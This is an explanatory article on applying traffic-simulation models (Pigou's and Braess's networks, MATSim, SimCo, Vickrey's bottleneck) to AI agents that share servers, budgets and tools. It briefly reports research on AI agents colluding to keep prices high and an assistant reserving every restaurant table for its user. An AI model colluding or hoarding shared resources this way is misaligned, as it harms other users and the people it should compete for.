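# Using traffic simulation to study AI agents that share scarce resources

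## How shared roads produce outcomes that no traveller intends

Traffic simulation uses computer models to study how people and vehicles move through a transport network. Planners use it to test a new road or bus line before anyone pays for it. In an agent-based simulation, many simulated travellers each choose a route, a departure time or a means of transport, and the researcher observes the collective result instead of assuming it. This method suits the study of congestion because a traffic jam is the unintended result of thousands of separate decisions about how to get to work.

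Suppose a short road and a longer ring road both lead into a city. The short road is quicker when traffic is light, so drivers take it until it is as slow as the ring road. Each driver has chosen sensibly, given what the others did, but their total travel time would have been lower if some of them had taken the ring road instead.

AI agents can end up in the same position. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user over many steps, usually with a large language model deciding what to do next. A few hundred agents might have access to a fast server and a slower one with plenty of spare capacity. Each agent picks the fast server because it normally replies sooner, and the queue there grows until it is no quicker than the other. The users as a group then wait longer than they need to, even though each agent has served its own user competently.

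Economists call the missing item in these decisions an externality: a cost or benefit that one user's choice places on others and that the user does not bear. Nguyen, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of agent-based traffic simulators*, trace the externalities of transport to the fact that many people use the infrastructure and none of them owns it. Game theorists have a name for the whole situation, a congestion game, in which the cost of an option depends on how many others choose it. As Roughgarden explains in *Routing Games* (2007), what a driver pays in such a game depends on the route and on the amount of traffic along it, never on who the other drivers are. (An AI service that lets some customers jump the queue already breaks that condition.)

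### Pigou's two roads

The smallest useful example dates from 1920, when the economist Arthur Pigou compared two roads in *The Economics of Welfare*. According to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013), he wanted to show that industries with decreasing returns needed a tax on their output. He was wrong about that, but the two-road example is still used.

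In the modern version, one road is wide and roundabout and always takes the same time, say, an hour. The other is short and narrow and takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes an hour if everyone uses it and half an hour if half of them do. There are so many drivers that one more or less makes no noticeable difference to the travel time.

Travel time on the narrow road never exceeds 1, whatever the other drivers do, and it is less than 1 as long as anyone stays on the wide road. So all the drivers end up on the narrow road, each with a travel time of 1. This is the user equilibrium, an allocation in which no driver can shorten their own trip by switching roads while the others stay where they are.

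The system optimum is the allocation of drivers with the lowest total travel time. A share 1 − x of the drivers takes the wide road and needs one hour, while a share x takes the other road and needs x hours, so the average travel time is 1 − x + x² hours. That is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still need an hour and the other half need thirty minutes. Nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium, but the arrangement does not last because any driver on the wide road could halve their travel time by switching.

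The externality accounts for the whole gap. Total travel time on the narrow road is x times x, so extra traffic raises it at the rate 2x. Half of this is the newcomer's own travel time, and the other half is the externality, the delay to drivers already there. Drivers compare only their own x with the travel time of 1 on the wide road, so they keep joining the narrow road until x reaches 1. If they counted the full 2x, they would stop at one half, which is the optimum.

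The price of anarchy measures this loss by dividing the total travel time at the worst equilibrium by the total travel time at the system optimum. Here it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden proves that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network, whatever its size or layout, provided that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic and the travel time on each road rises linearly with its traffic. Under these conditions, selfish routing adds at most a third to the optimal total travel time.

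The ceiling of 4/3 on the ratio of equilibrium to optimal average travel time holds only when travel times rise linearly with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives a ceiling of 3√3/(3√3 − 2), or about 1.63, for quadratic travel times, and the ceiling for cubic ones works out at about 1.90. No ceiling covers all curves. If the travel time on the narrow road is x to the power of 10, the equilibrium average is still 1, but sending about a fifth of the drivers to the wide road lowers it to roughly 0.28 because congestion on the narrow road nearly disappears. Queues at a server also lengthen steeply as the load nears capacity, so applying the 4/3 figure to computing may badly underestimate the possible loss.

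### Braess's free link

In Pigou's example, the drivers still benefit from using the road they crowd onto, but the mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that a new road can leave every driver worse off.

Roughgarden uses a simplified version of the network, in which two routes lead from a start to a destination. The northern route begins with a narrow stretch, where the travel time is x, the share of drivers who use it, and ends with a wide stretch, where the travel time is always 1. The southern route has a wide stretch first and a narrow one last. Traffic splits evenly between the routes, so every driver's trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

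Now suppose someone builds a link from the midpoint of the northern route to the midpoint of the southern one, so short and wide that crossing it takes no time. While traffic is still evenly split, a driver who takes the northern narrow stretch, the link and then the southern narrow stretch has a travel time of 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1. That is less than 1.5, so other drivers switch too, until everyone uses both narrow stretches and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Returning to an old route doesn't help, because that now takes 1 + 1 = 2 as well. The link has raised everyone's travel time from 1.5 to 2, and the average would be lowest if no one used it.

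In the original example, translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the added link slows traffic only at intermediate levels of demand. With six units of traffic, each journey takes 83 units of time without the link and 92 with it. With two units of traffic, everyone uses the link and the journey takes 52 instead of 61. With twenty, nobody uses it and the journey takes 160 either way. A planner who simulated only light and heavy traffic would see no reason to object to the road.

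Braess also judged outcomes differently from most later writers. His optimum minimises the longest travel time that anyone has, and he asked whether a planner can require some people to accept a long drive to lower the mean. By his measure, Braess's network still does worse at equilibrium than at the optimum, at 92 against 83, but Pigou's does not, because its longest journey takes a full hour in both cases. An operator of an AI service also has to choose whether to judge outcomes by the average wait or the longest one.

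In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short web page, Braess plays down the word "paradox" and calls the effect merely counterintuitive. He attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum, and says the same may happen in computer networks.

Both examples compare end states and leave out how drivers get from one to the other. *A Ubiquitous Collective Tragedy in Transport* (2022) models this process for commuters who choose between modes such as cars, buses and bicycles. Each day some of them switch to a mode that is faster than the city's average, until every mode takes equally long. Unless all the modes are alike, the average commute gets longer on the way to this equilibrium from some starting points, even though each person who switches does so to save time. In the model, as with Braess's link, a new mode that is quick when empty but slows everyone else down can attract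 many users and leave the city slower than before.

### Three failures that look alike

A bad collective outcome looks like a long queue. Such a queue can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

In a social dilemma, each user's best choice leads to a result worse for the group than another available one. Because the equilibrium itself is bad, users can arrive at it even when they are perfectly informed and calculate perfectly. Pigou's narrow road is the simplest road example, and the crowded fast server is the equivalent in computing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later. This is convenient for the first person to try it, but nobody can get a table once everybody's assistant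 does the same.

In a coordination failure, by contrast, a good equilibrium exists but the users miss it. If Pigou's wide road becomes a second narrow one, the travel time on each road equals its share of the traffic. An even split gives everyone a travel time of 1/2 and is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. But if all the drivers hear on the radio that the north road is clear, they all take it and their travel time is 1, and the next morning they may all switch to the south road. The same thing happens when many agents choose between two identical servers using the same load report. Agents built on the same model may be especially prone to it, since they tend to reason alike. The standard puzzle of this type is the El Farol problem, about a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews research on this problem in which varied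 strategies matter more than clever ones, and even simple agents keep attendance near capacity if their strategies differ enough.

Sometimes users need to make the same choice instead of different ones. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on the American practice of pulling to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian practice of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the untrained copies. Either practice would have worked if both copies had followed it.

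Users can also get stuck in the worse of two equilibria. Roughgarden gives an example with a triangle of one-way links joining points u, v and w. Four players each send one unit of traffic: from u to v, from u to w, from v to w and from w to v. The two links into u have no delay, and the delay on each of the others equals the number of players using it. If all four players take the direct link, each has a delay of 1, for a total of 4. If all four go the long way round, the two starting at u have a delay of 3 each and the other two have a delay of 2 each, for a total of 10. Yet no player can shorten their delay by switching alone. The player going from u to v would join two others on the direct link and still have a delay of 3. The slower pattern is therefore also an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 10/4, or 2.5.

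That is well above 4/3, even though delays rise linearly with traffic, because each player here makes up a large share of the traffic. This probably describes AI agents better than a crowd of commuters does, at least where a few heavy users share one cluster of machines. Roughgarden shows a network in which two players, one sending twice as much traffic as the other, have no equilibrium if each must send all its traffic along a single route. Whichever routes they choose, at least one of them would do better by switching. A simulation of such users may therefore never settle, even if it has no bug.

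The remaining failure is the depletion of a stock that renews slowly. Congestion clears by midnight, but wear to the road surface remains, and if heavy lorries damage it faster than crews can mend it, each year starts with a worse road than the last. A computing equivalent is a prepaid budget of model calls that a company's agents share and that is topped up once a month. Agents that spend freely in the first week leave nothing for the fourth, even if no queue ever formed. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture and managed industrial pollution. The most advanced models of that time kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs.

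Depletion is often a social dilemma as well, and Hammond and colleagues classify it as one. It deserves separate treatment here because a traffic model that starts each day with fresh, empty roads cannot show depletion, whatever the agents do.

To tell the three apart after a bad run, a researcher can ask whether any single agent could have done better by switching alone. If so, the outcome was not an equilibrium, and the agents either failed to coordinate or had not finished adjusting. If not, the researcher can then look for a better equilibrium that the agents missed. If there is none, the game is a social dilemma, and better information will not help. Pigou's drivers, for example, already know everything about both roads. Improving the outcome requires changing what the agents pay or what they want. Depletion needs a separate check of whether today's use reduces what is available tomorrow.

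### From travellers to AI agents

Traffic researchers built tools for simulated travellers, and the proposal is to use those tools to study AI agents that share scarce resources.

Nguyen and colleagues name social dilemmas in the use of resources as one of three topics for which agent-based traffic simulators are well suited, alongside digital connectivity and new forms of mobility. Their paper covers only road transport, but it defines an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that acts on its own to meet the objectives its designers gave it. That definition fits a modern AI agent almost exactly, though the two kinds of agent are less alike than it suggests. A simulator's agent represents a person, and the modeller writes its decision rule and usually fits it to data about people. An AI agent is itself the object of study, and its behaviour comes from training.

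Hammond and colleagues argue that developers test AI systems one at a time even though the systems will increasingly interact, and that making each agent faithful to its user does not prevent trouble when users' interests diverge. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens among agents with the same goal, and conflict among agents whose goals partly differ. Collusion happens when agents that should compete cooperate instead, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Seven risk factors can contribute to any of these failures, including private information, feedback loops between systems that adapt to each other, and the difficulty of making credible promises.

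The road cases do not fit those categories exactly. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome that could be improved for some agent without hurting another, so Pigou's equilibrium qualifies even though no driver is hostile. Drivers who crowd onto one of two identical roads fall somewhere between miscoordination and conflict, since each wants a quick journey for themselves and not for the group. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable. If they are right, stronger models would help with the two identical servers but might not reduce crowding on the fast one.

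They also list communication networks, web services and roads as common resources that companies' AI agents may soon use or manage, and they call for more simulations and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. It is therefore natural to try extending results from traffic simulators to AI deployments, but this remains an inference that needs testing. The mathematics applies when users choose separately, options get worse as more users choose them, and each user pursues their own interest. Shared servers plausibly meet the first two conditions.

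The third is in real doubt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, start from the worry that competent assistants, each acting rationally for the people it serves, will together produce poor results. But Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language-model agents tended to cooperate when they had the chance, in games that included one about dividing network capacity, though the result depended on the prompt and the model. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) also cites earlier work in which self-interested learning programs did significantly better on Braess's network than the equilibrium of 2. For AI agents, the user equilibrium is therefore safer as a reference point than as a prediction of their behaviour.

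## Choosing a traffic simulator and modelling different travellers

Pigou's example can be solved in a line of algebra because all its drivers are alike and make only one choice. Once travellers differ, or can choose when to leave as well as which road to take, the algebra becomes unmanageable and a simulation is worthwhile. The modeller then has to decide how much of the traffic to represent.

### Levels of detail

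A macroscopic simulation treats traffic as a flow, like water in pipes, and contains no individual vehicles. A microscopic simulation represents every traveller, vehicle and traffic light separately. A mesoscopic simulation is in between and may track single vehicles, but it models their interactions only roughly. Nguyen and colleagues add a nanoscopic level, which includes details as fine as gear changes and is mainly useful for research on self-driving cars.

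Macroscopic, mesoscopic and microscopic models can all show that a shared road slows down as it fills. A macroscopic model runs quickly, needs little data, and is enough for estimating the total delay on a motorway. But it doesn't represent individual drivers, so it can't show who bears the delay, or how someone who remembers last week's jam leaves earlier. A mesoscopic model can show both, but it will miss a jam that starts because one driver brakes too hard. Studying that kind of jam requires a microscopic model, which includes lanes, junctions and signals and takes longer to run.

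MATSim, an open-source program that began at ETH Zurich, does not fit neatly under any one of these labels. It follows each person through a whole day but treats each stretch of road as a simple queue, with limits on how many cars can leave per second and how many fit on the road. A car joins the back of the queue, waits at least as long as the drive would take on an empty road, and leaves once it has reached the front and the next road has room. When a road is full, the queue backs up into the roads behind it and delays people who never meant to use the full one, an externality that is absent from Pigou's two-road example.

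Modellers often simulate only a sample of the population to save time. If they simulate one traveller in ten, they also have to cut every road's capacity to a tenth. Otherwise both the congestion and the externality disappear from the model.

### One commuter's day in MATSim

A MATSim run starts from an initial demand, which gives every agent a plan for the day: where to go, when, and by what means of transport. The program executes all the plans together on the road network, then scores how each agent's day went. In replanning, some agents alter a plan and the rest choose among the plans they remember. The program repeats this loop, often hundreds of times, until the average score levels off. Each iteration replays the same day, so the loop searches for good plans and does not forecast how travel would change from week to week. For the final analysis, the researcher uses a log of everything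 that happened on the roads.

The score of a plan adds up points for activities and for trips, and trips usually lose points. Leaving out some smaller terms, such as a penalty for changing buses, it is

score = Σ over activities [6 · T · ln(t / t₀) − 18 · L] + Σ over trips [C − 6 · h − m].

For an activity, t is the number of hours spent on it, T is its typical length, and L is how many hours late it began. MATSim sets t₀, the length at which an activity starts to earn points, so that every activity of typical length earns 60. For a trip, h is the number of hours on the road, m is the money spent, and C is a constant for the means of transport. The numbers are MATSim's defaults, with one unit of money worth one point. Because of the logarithm, each extra hour at home or at work adds less than the one before. An agent loses 6 points directly for each hour on the road, and about another 6 because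 that hour can't be spent on activities.

Anna is an invented commuter who typically spends 15 hours at home and 8 at work. She leaves home at 8:15, should start work by 9:00 and leaves work at 17:00. Her trip home always takes half an hour, and driving costs her no money.

In the first iteration she takes the short road, like everybody else. The trip lasts an hour and she arrives 15 minutes late. She earns 58.5 points at home and 58.5 at work, loses 9 for an hour and a half of travel and 4.5 for being late, and ends up with 103.5.

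For the second iteration, the program happens to pick Anna to try a new route. It copies her plan, looks for the quickest way through the traffic it has just recorded and finds a ring road that takes 45 minutes. She arrives on time and scores 111.0.

Before the third iteration she chooses between her two plans. In the sample settings that MATSim publishes, an agent has a 10% chance of getting a new route and a 90% chance of choosing among the plans it remembers. It can remember four, and when it has more than that, it drops the one with the lowest score. The probability of choosing plan i is

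P(i) = exp(μ · Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μ · Sⱼ),

where S is a plan's score and μ determines how strongly scores steer the choice. (Economists call this a multinomial logit. MATSim normally uses a variant that moves towards the same proportions over many iterations.) With μ = 1, Anna's chance of going back to the short road is less than one in a thousand, so she takes the ring road again. By now many other agents have discovered it too. The trip takes 55 minutes, she is ten minutes late, and her score falls to 106.0.

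Meanwhile, the short road has emptied and would take Anna only 45 minutes. Her remembered score for it is still 103.5, because MATSim updates only the score of the plan an agent has just used. She has about a 7.5% chance of trying the short road in the fourth iteration. If she does, she scores 111.0, which replaces the old score. If she always chose the plan with the highest remembered score, she would stay on the ring road. MATSim's developers advise against using that rule by itself because a single jam can make an agent avoid a good road permanently.

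Agents in such a loop also exploit mistakes in the scoring. MATSim joins the last activity of the day to the first, so that evening and early morning count as a single stay at home. An agent who left home at three in the morning and came back at six the next morning therefore had a stay of minus three hours. Negative stays originally scored zero, so agents soon lengthened them to gain time for earning points elsewhere. The developers had to add a penalty that grows with the length of the negative stay.

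### Why the loop leads to a user equilibrium

Anna's score includes her own travel time and lateness. The delay her car causes lowers other people's scores, but those scores don't affect which plans she keeps. Every agent therefore drops the plans that are bad for it, until hardly any agent has a better plan in memory than the one it is using. This state is a user equilibrium, or close to it. The same process of copying, altering and discarding plans would move toward the system optimum if the program kept the plans that raised the population's total score.

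The equilibrium is only approximate, partly because agents can only choose among plans they have found and partly because they choose with some randomness. The randomness can have a large effect. Suppose Pigou's drivers choose by the logit rule and an hour is worth 12 points. If a share w of them takes the wide road, the narrow road is quicker by w hours, and the shares settle where w = 1 / (1 + exp(12w)). Then w is about 15% and the average travel time is 0.87 hours, compared with 1 hour at the exact equilibrium and 0.75 at the optimum. Random choice closes half the gap between the two even though no driver cares about anyone else, and a researcher who overlooked the randomness might mistake its effect for cooperation.

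The result also depends on μ. MATSim's terminology page gives a default of 2, while its source file *ScoringConfigGroup.java* gives 1. With μ set to 2, the average in Pigou's example rises to 0.91 hours. Anyone who reports results from such a model should therefore include the value of μ.

Randomness also makes it harder to compare runs. MATSim's developers warn that if some agents change their plans after a new toll, it is unclear which of them changed because of the toll and which because of a different random draw. Repeating a run doesn't help, since MATSim starts from the same random seed unless the user changes it. The modeller has to run the simulation with and without the toll, using several seeds for each, and compare the averages.

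### What POLARIS, SimMobility and SUMO offer

Other simulators divide the traveller's decisions differently. Nguyen and colleagues review POLARIS (from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States), SimMobility (from an alliance between MIT and Singapore) and SUMO (from the German Aerospace Center).

| Simulator | What a traveller can decide | Time scale | How to replace the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
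| MATSim | Route, departure time, means of transport, destination | One day, replayed many times | Write a new scoring or replanning module in Java |
| POLARIS | Departure time, destination, route, changes to the day's schedule | Hours within a day | Change one of the parts that make up the traveller, in C++ |
| SimMobility | Where to live and whether to own a car; route and means of transport; driving manoeuvres | From long-term moves down to braking | Work on one of three linked simulators, in C++ |
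| SUMO | Route, lane changes, acceleration | Moment to moment, up to a whole trip | Control the vehicles from a separate program |

POLARIS builds a traveller out of smaller agents for perception, routing, movement and planning activities, so a modeller can change how people choose routes without changing the rest. Users can make some changes without programming, by setting the weights that POLARIS's *Demand Parameters* lists for personal circumstances, such as a low household income or having a car available for the commute. The traffic advances in six-second steps by default, according to POLARIS's *Scenario File Parameters*.

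SimMobility covers the widest range of decisions. Its three simulators share one database, so the same simulated person can buy a car in one and brake for a red light in another. This suits questions such as whether self-driving taxis will lead people to move to the suburbs, but most of SimMobility would go unused in a study of tomorrow's route choices.

SUMO simulates vehicles in fine detail. It is not agent-based itself, but it has an interface through which another program can observe and steer the vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues describe a set-up in which agents in a separate program choose the routes while SUMO handles accelerating, braking and changing lanes. They add that researchers have used reinforcement learning in this set-up. SUMO is therefore the easiest of the four simulators to connect to a learned agent, and RouteRL and URB, two packages for training agents to choose routes,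 build on it.

### How travellers differ

Heterogeneity means lasting differences between agents in their preferences, information or decision rules. The easiest difference to model is the value of time. Under MATSim's defaults, an hour is worth 12 units of money to everyone, so each traveller would pay up to 3 units to save a quarter of an hour. If a toll road saves exactly that much time and every driver takes the better option, all of them use it at a toll of 2.90 and none at 3.10. If the value of an hour instead ranges evenly from 6 to 18 across the population, the same increase drives away only about 7% of all drivers. (Both figures ignore the time that the remaining drivers gain as the road empties.) Modelling travellers as identical can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a small price change.

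People also differ in what they expect from each option. In *Modeling sustainable mobility*, Weyer, Adelt and Philipp (2023) score each option by adding up p × U over a person's goals, where U is how much the person cares about a goal and p is how likely the person thinks the option is to achieve it. In their example, two people have the same expectations. Both give the car a 0.8 chance of being fast and a 0.3 chance of being cheap, and the bicycle a 0.3 chance of being fast and a 0.8 chance of being cheap. Person A rates speed at 10 and cheapness at 4, so the car scores 10 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 9.2 and the bicycle 6.2. Person B rates speed at 3 and cheapness at 8, and prefers the bicycle by 7.3 to 4.8. No fuel tax would move A to the bicycle, because the car would still score 8.0 even if A gave it no chance of being cheap.

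Expectations can also be wrong. For example, a traveller who has never noticed the bus stop round the corner will give the bus a low p no matter how good the service is.

Habits are harder to measure. *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)* (Adelt, Weyer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of formula in a simulation framework for testing ways to steer a transport or energy system. The team surveyed 506 people about what they wanted from a trip and sorted them into five types, including "penny-pinchers", who want to travel cheaply, and "convenient" travellers, who want comfort. But when agents followed the survey answers, far too many of them cycled. The team attributed this to routines that people don't think of when they fill in a questionnaire. To bring the simulated choices closer to real ones, they changed the mix of types and gave agents an extra preference for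 car, bicycle or public transport, so the habits in SimCo partly correct for errors in the survey.

### Tolls and bans in SimCo

Adelt and colleagues then used SimCo to compare ways of getting people out of their cars. Their network has 600 places and 1,311 one-way connections, modelled on a medium-sized German town. The five types of agent add up to 4,500 agents, although the paper also gives a total of 6,000. The agents travel to work, shops and other places by car, bicycle or public transport. They pay to travel and earn money when they reach a destination. A run lasts 8,000 steps, or about 56 simulated days.

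In the reference case, nobody intervenes. Under soft control, the cost of driving on a road rises in steps once traffic or pollution reaches 60% of a set limit, and comes down when the level falls. Under strong control, an automatic operator bans cars from the road at 80% of the limit and lets them back in later. A fourth case combines soft and strong control.

| | Road capacity in use | Long-term emissions, as % of limit | Car | Bicycle | Public transport |
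|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.4% | 33.3% | 62.5% | 31.6% | 5.9% |
| Soft control | 15.8% | 24.7% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 16.5% |
| Strong control | 19.1% | 28.9% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| Both | 16.4% | 24.7% | 39.0% | 49.9% | 11.1% |

Adelt and colleagues conclude that soft control is the most effective, since it cuts car use much more than bans do, and adding bans to it achieves almost nothing. But their explanation of the result considerably weakens this conclusion. When an agent's debts exceed a limit, a copy of a randomly chosen remaining agent replaces it. After about 1,000 steps of soft control, agents that insisted on driving began to go bankrupt, and copies of agents with cheaper habits replaced them. Much of the fall in car use therefore probably comes from a change in the town's population. Bans don't bankrupt drivers in the same way, so agents that strongly prefer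 driving stay in the town and drive again as soon as they can.

The team chose this mechanism because it was easier to program than letting each agent learn. But a real town cannot replace its motorists with cyclists, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a fixed population before concluding that charges change behaviour more than bans do.

### Learning from other travellers

Anna learns only from her own trips, but people also pick up travel habits from each other. *Utilizing a multi-agent simulation with consideration of social aspects of travellers' behaviour*, by Sunitiyoso, Avineri and Chatterjee, describes how people may copy whoever is doing best, whatever most others do, or someone who resembles them. To measure how strong such influences are, the team asked 178 students in Bristol how inclined they were to join a car-sharing scheme and how much the opinion of somebody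 close to them mattered. The team used the answers to give each simulated traveller a starting preference and a weight for other people's influence, so some agents are easily swayed and others hardly at all.

Copying can change the outcome of a social dilemma. When commuters choose between car and bus, each gets to work sooner by car, but if everyone drives, the roads clog up and all of them would have been better off on the bus. *Modelling a Social Dilemma of Commuters' Mode Choice with Inductive Learning Machines* (Sunitiyoso and Matsumoto, 2004) simulated commuters who learn from experience, with an evolutionary process that favours successful rules. The model settled at the user equilibrium, as standard theory predicts.

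*Modelling a social dilemma of mode choice based on commuters' expectations* (Sunitiyoso and Matsumoto, 2009) presents a later model in which commuters copy either the members of their group with the best results or the majority. Cooperation became possible in this model, provided that commuters interacted in groups, had a strong tendency to conform and held optimistic "bandwagon" expectations, roughly the belief that others will join in once some people cooperate.

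It makes sense that conformity matters. A driver gets to work before a bus passenger caught in the same traffic, so commuters who copy the most successful person they know will take up driving. Those who copy the majority stay on the bus as long as most of their group does. Copying the majority would also keep a group of drivers in their cars, so optimism is presumably also needed to get some of them to switch first. The two models differ mainly in how commuters learn, which the modeller chooses. A simulation in which travellers cooperate is therefore weak evidence that real travellers would, unless data support the learning rule.

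### Do MATSim's travellers differ enough?

Weyer and colleagues complain that MATSim's agents simply choose whatever has performed best in time and cost, although real people value these differently. To address this, they built SimCo's types of traveller into a MATSim model of the Ruhr, a German conurbation of about five million people. The model has 50,000 ordinary MATSim agents as background traffic and 25,683 agents who represent students and staff at three universities. The university agents are divided into five types based on a survey of 10,782 people.

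The team then made cycling more comfortable, as secure bicycle parking might. Tripling the original comfort raised the share of trips made by bicycle by 2.5 percentage points. The share rose most among the pragmatic agents, by 4.1 points, followed by the indifferent ones, by 3.1. It rose by less than 2 points in each of the two environmentally minded groups, probably because many of them cycled already. When driving also became very expensive, the agents who care most about comfort drove more than before, by 1.4 points. Weyer and colleagues suggest that emptier roads may have led them to drive more, though they have yet to confirm this. A model with identical travellers could not have produced that reaction, because it requires some agents to drive more when others drive less.

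Their criticism holds for MATSim's default settings. In *Agent-Based Modeling of Heterogeneous Travel Preferences with MATSim*, Rakow (2025) confirms that agents normally all value time and money in the same way, with a few exceptions, and therefore switch too readily when another means of transport becomes slightly better.

MATSim now lets modellers give each subpopulation its own scoring values, and its interface *ScoringParametersForPerson* returns values for each individual. By June 2025 it also included code that draws every agent's preferences from a statistical distribution. Rakow and Nagel, whose paper on the method has the same title as Rakow's slides, estimate the distribution from travel diaries kept by people in Berlin. The program draws each agent's preferences once, at the start, and keeps them for the whole run.

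In tests against the Berlin diaries, the log-likelihood improved from −43,144 to −15,684. This measure is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people actually made, so confident mistakes lower it most. A choice given a 1% probability lowers the total by 4.6, and one given 40% lowers it by 0.9. The old model nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%, and that option was often wrong. The new model's most likely option was correct less often, but the model gave a better idea of how people respond to change. When bicycles became 2 km/h faster, cycling rose by 31.4%, which Rakow and Nagel consider close to what earlier studies found. The new method did not improve the modelling of trips as a car passenger, which depend more on whether someone in the household can give a lift than on taste.

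So the criticism now applies only to MATSim's default behaviour, not to what it can do. Individual tastes are also only one kind of heterogeneity. A modeller who wants agents to copy their neighbours, as in the car-or-bus model, still has to program that behaviour.

### Choosing the smallest model that will do

Nguyen and colleagues warn that unnecessary detail makes a model more complex and increases the data it needs. Such detail also gives the modeller more settings to adjust until the results look right. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest model that includes the externality, the differences between agents and the decision under study.

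A page of code is enough to model drivers choosing between two roads. Modelling a rush-hour toll that makes some people leave earlier requires queues that build up over the morning and travellers with different schedules, so MATSim is a reasonable choice. SUMO is the better fit for jams caused by braking. Modelling how bus travel spreads through imitation requires a network of who knows whom but hardly any roads, so a general tool such as NetLogo, which SimCo uses, can handle it.

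A simulation of AI agents that share a few servers needs a queue, a choice and some memory of how earlier choices turned out. A short purpose-built program can provide these without lanes or census data. The size of the simulation matters more here than in traffic research, because a decision that takes a rule-based agent almost no computation may require a call to a large language model. The Ruhr study ran 500 iterations for each setting. If a language model chose the plan for each of the 25,683 university travellers in every iteration, each setting would take about 12.8 million calls.

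## Turning a road model into a model of shared compute, bandwidth or tools

A short program that simulates AI agents sharing servers can still take most of its parts from the road model. In the table below, latency is the time between a request and its answer, and tokens are the word fragments that language model providers use to measure, limit and bill text.

| Road model | Computing | Match | Why |
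|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Server | Close | Both slow down as they fill, though a server may also turn requests away |
| Route | Provider | Loose | Two roads lead to the same place, but two providers' models give different answers at different prices |
| Departure time | Request time | Close | Both determine who else is in the queue, though an agent makes many requests in one job |
| Travel time | Latency | Close | Both grow with the load, though latency also depends on the length of the answer |
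| Toll | Price or token budget | Loose | The price of a token is usually the same at busy and quiet times, and a budget is a cap, not a charge |

A network connection or a shared tool, such as a program that runs tests, can take the server's place.

Latency can rise much more steeply than travel time does in Pigou's example. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a test in which two copies of a language model handled a load that one could not sustain. When the researchers shut one down, the median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20.

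An agent loses more by switching providers in the middle of a job than a driver does by switching roads, because the agent leaves its cache behind. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, cached text doesn't count towards the customer's input limit. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. The model therefore needs a penalty for switching providers.

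Token prices also resemble tolls only loosely because a driver pays the toll, while an agent's user pays for its tokens. The agent takes that cost into account only if its instructions or training make it do so. Spending caps work more like the shared monthly budget described earlier. Once a customer reaches Anthropic's cap, which is $500 a month on the lowest standard tier, the service stops until the first of the next month.

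### Choosing when to arrive: Vickrey's bottleneck

Pigou's drivers choose between roads, whereas the drivers in the economist William Vickrey's 1969 model must all pass the same bottleneck and choose only when to travel. Each driver dislikes queueing, arriving early and arriving late, and trades these off against each other. *The Bottleneck Model* (Small, 2015) reviews the work that followed.

Suppose 60 agents each write a news briefing that a user wants at 9:00, and each agent must send one request to a service that handles ten a minute. Ten is realistic for large requests. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for its model Claude Fable 5.2 is 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute, which ten requests of 50,000 tokens would use up. An agent loses 1 point for each minute in the queue, 0.5 for each minute the briefing is early, because it misses the latest news, and 2 for each minute it is late.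 Researchers commonly use these ratios for commuters, but they may be quite different for AI agents.

The service needs six minutes for all 60 requests, so most briefings can't be ready at exactly 9:00. At the user equilibrium every agent has the same cost, since otherwise some agent would pick a better time. The first and the last agent don't queue at all, so the first one's earliness must cost as much as the last one's lateness. That puts the first 4.8 minutes before 9:00 and the last 1.2 minutes after it, at a cost of 2.4 each. An agent whose request goes through at exactly 9:00 is neither early nor late, so it must have queued for 2.4 minutes. In general,

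cost per user = βγ / (β + γ) · N / s,

where β is the cost of a minute's earliness, γ the cost of a minute's lateness, N the number of users and s the number served per minute. Here that is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, and the total for 60 agents is 144.

In this pattern, the agents first send 20 requests a minute, twice what the service can handle. After 2.4 minutes, 24 requests are waiting. The agents then send about 3.3 a minute, and the queue shrinks to zero by the last request. The average wait is 1.2 minutes, so queueing accounts for 72 of the 144.

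If the agents sent ten requests a minute from the start, the answers would arrive at the same times as before, but no requests would queue. Only the 72 for earliness and lateness would remain, so the price of anarchy is 2. Doubling the service's capacity instead would also bring the total down to 72, but half of that would still be queueing. At either capacity, a researcher who records only latency will miss the half of the total that comes from earliness and lateness.

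The total of 144 doesn't depend on the penalty for a minute of queueing, as long as it is larger than the penalty for a minute of earliness. Raising the queueing penalty makes agents spread out further and queue for less time. But a user may barely mind if a program sits in a queue, and then the formula no longer applies. If early answers are as good as punctual ones, there is no problem to solve, because the agents can start sooner.

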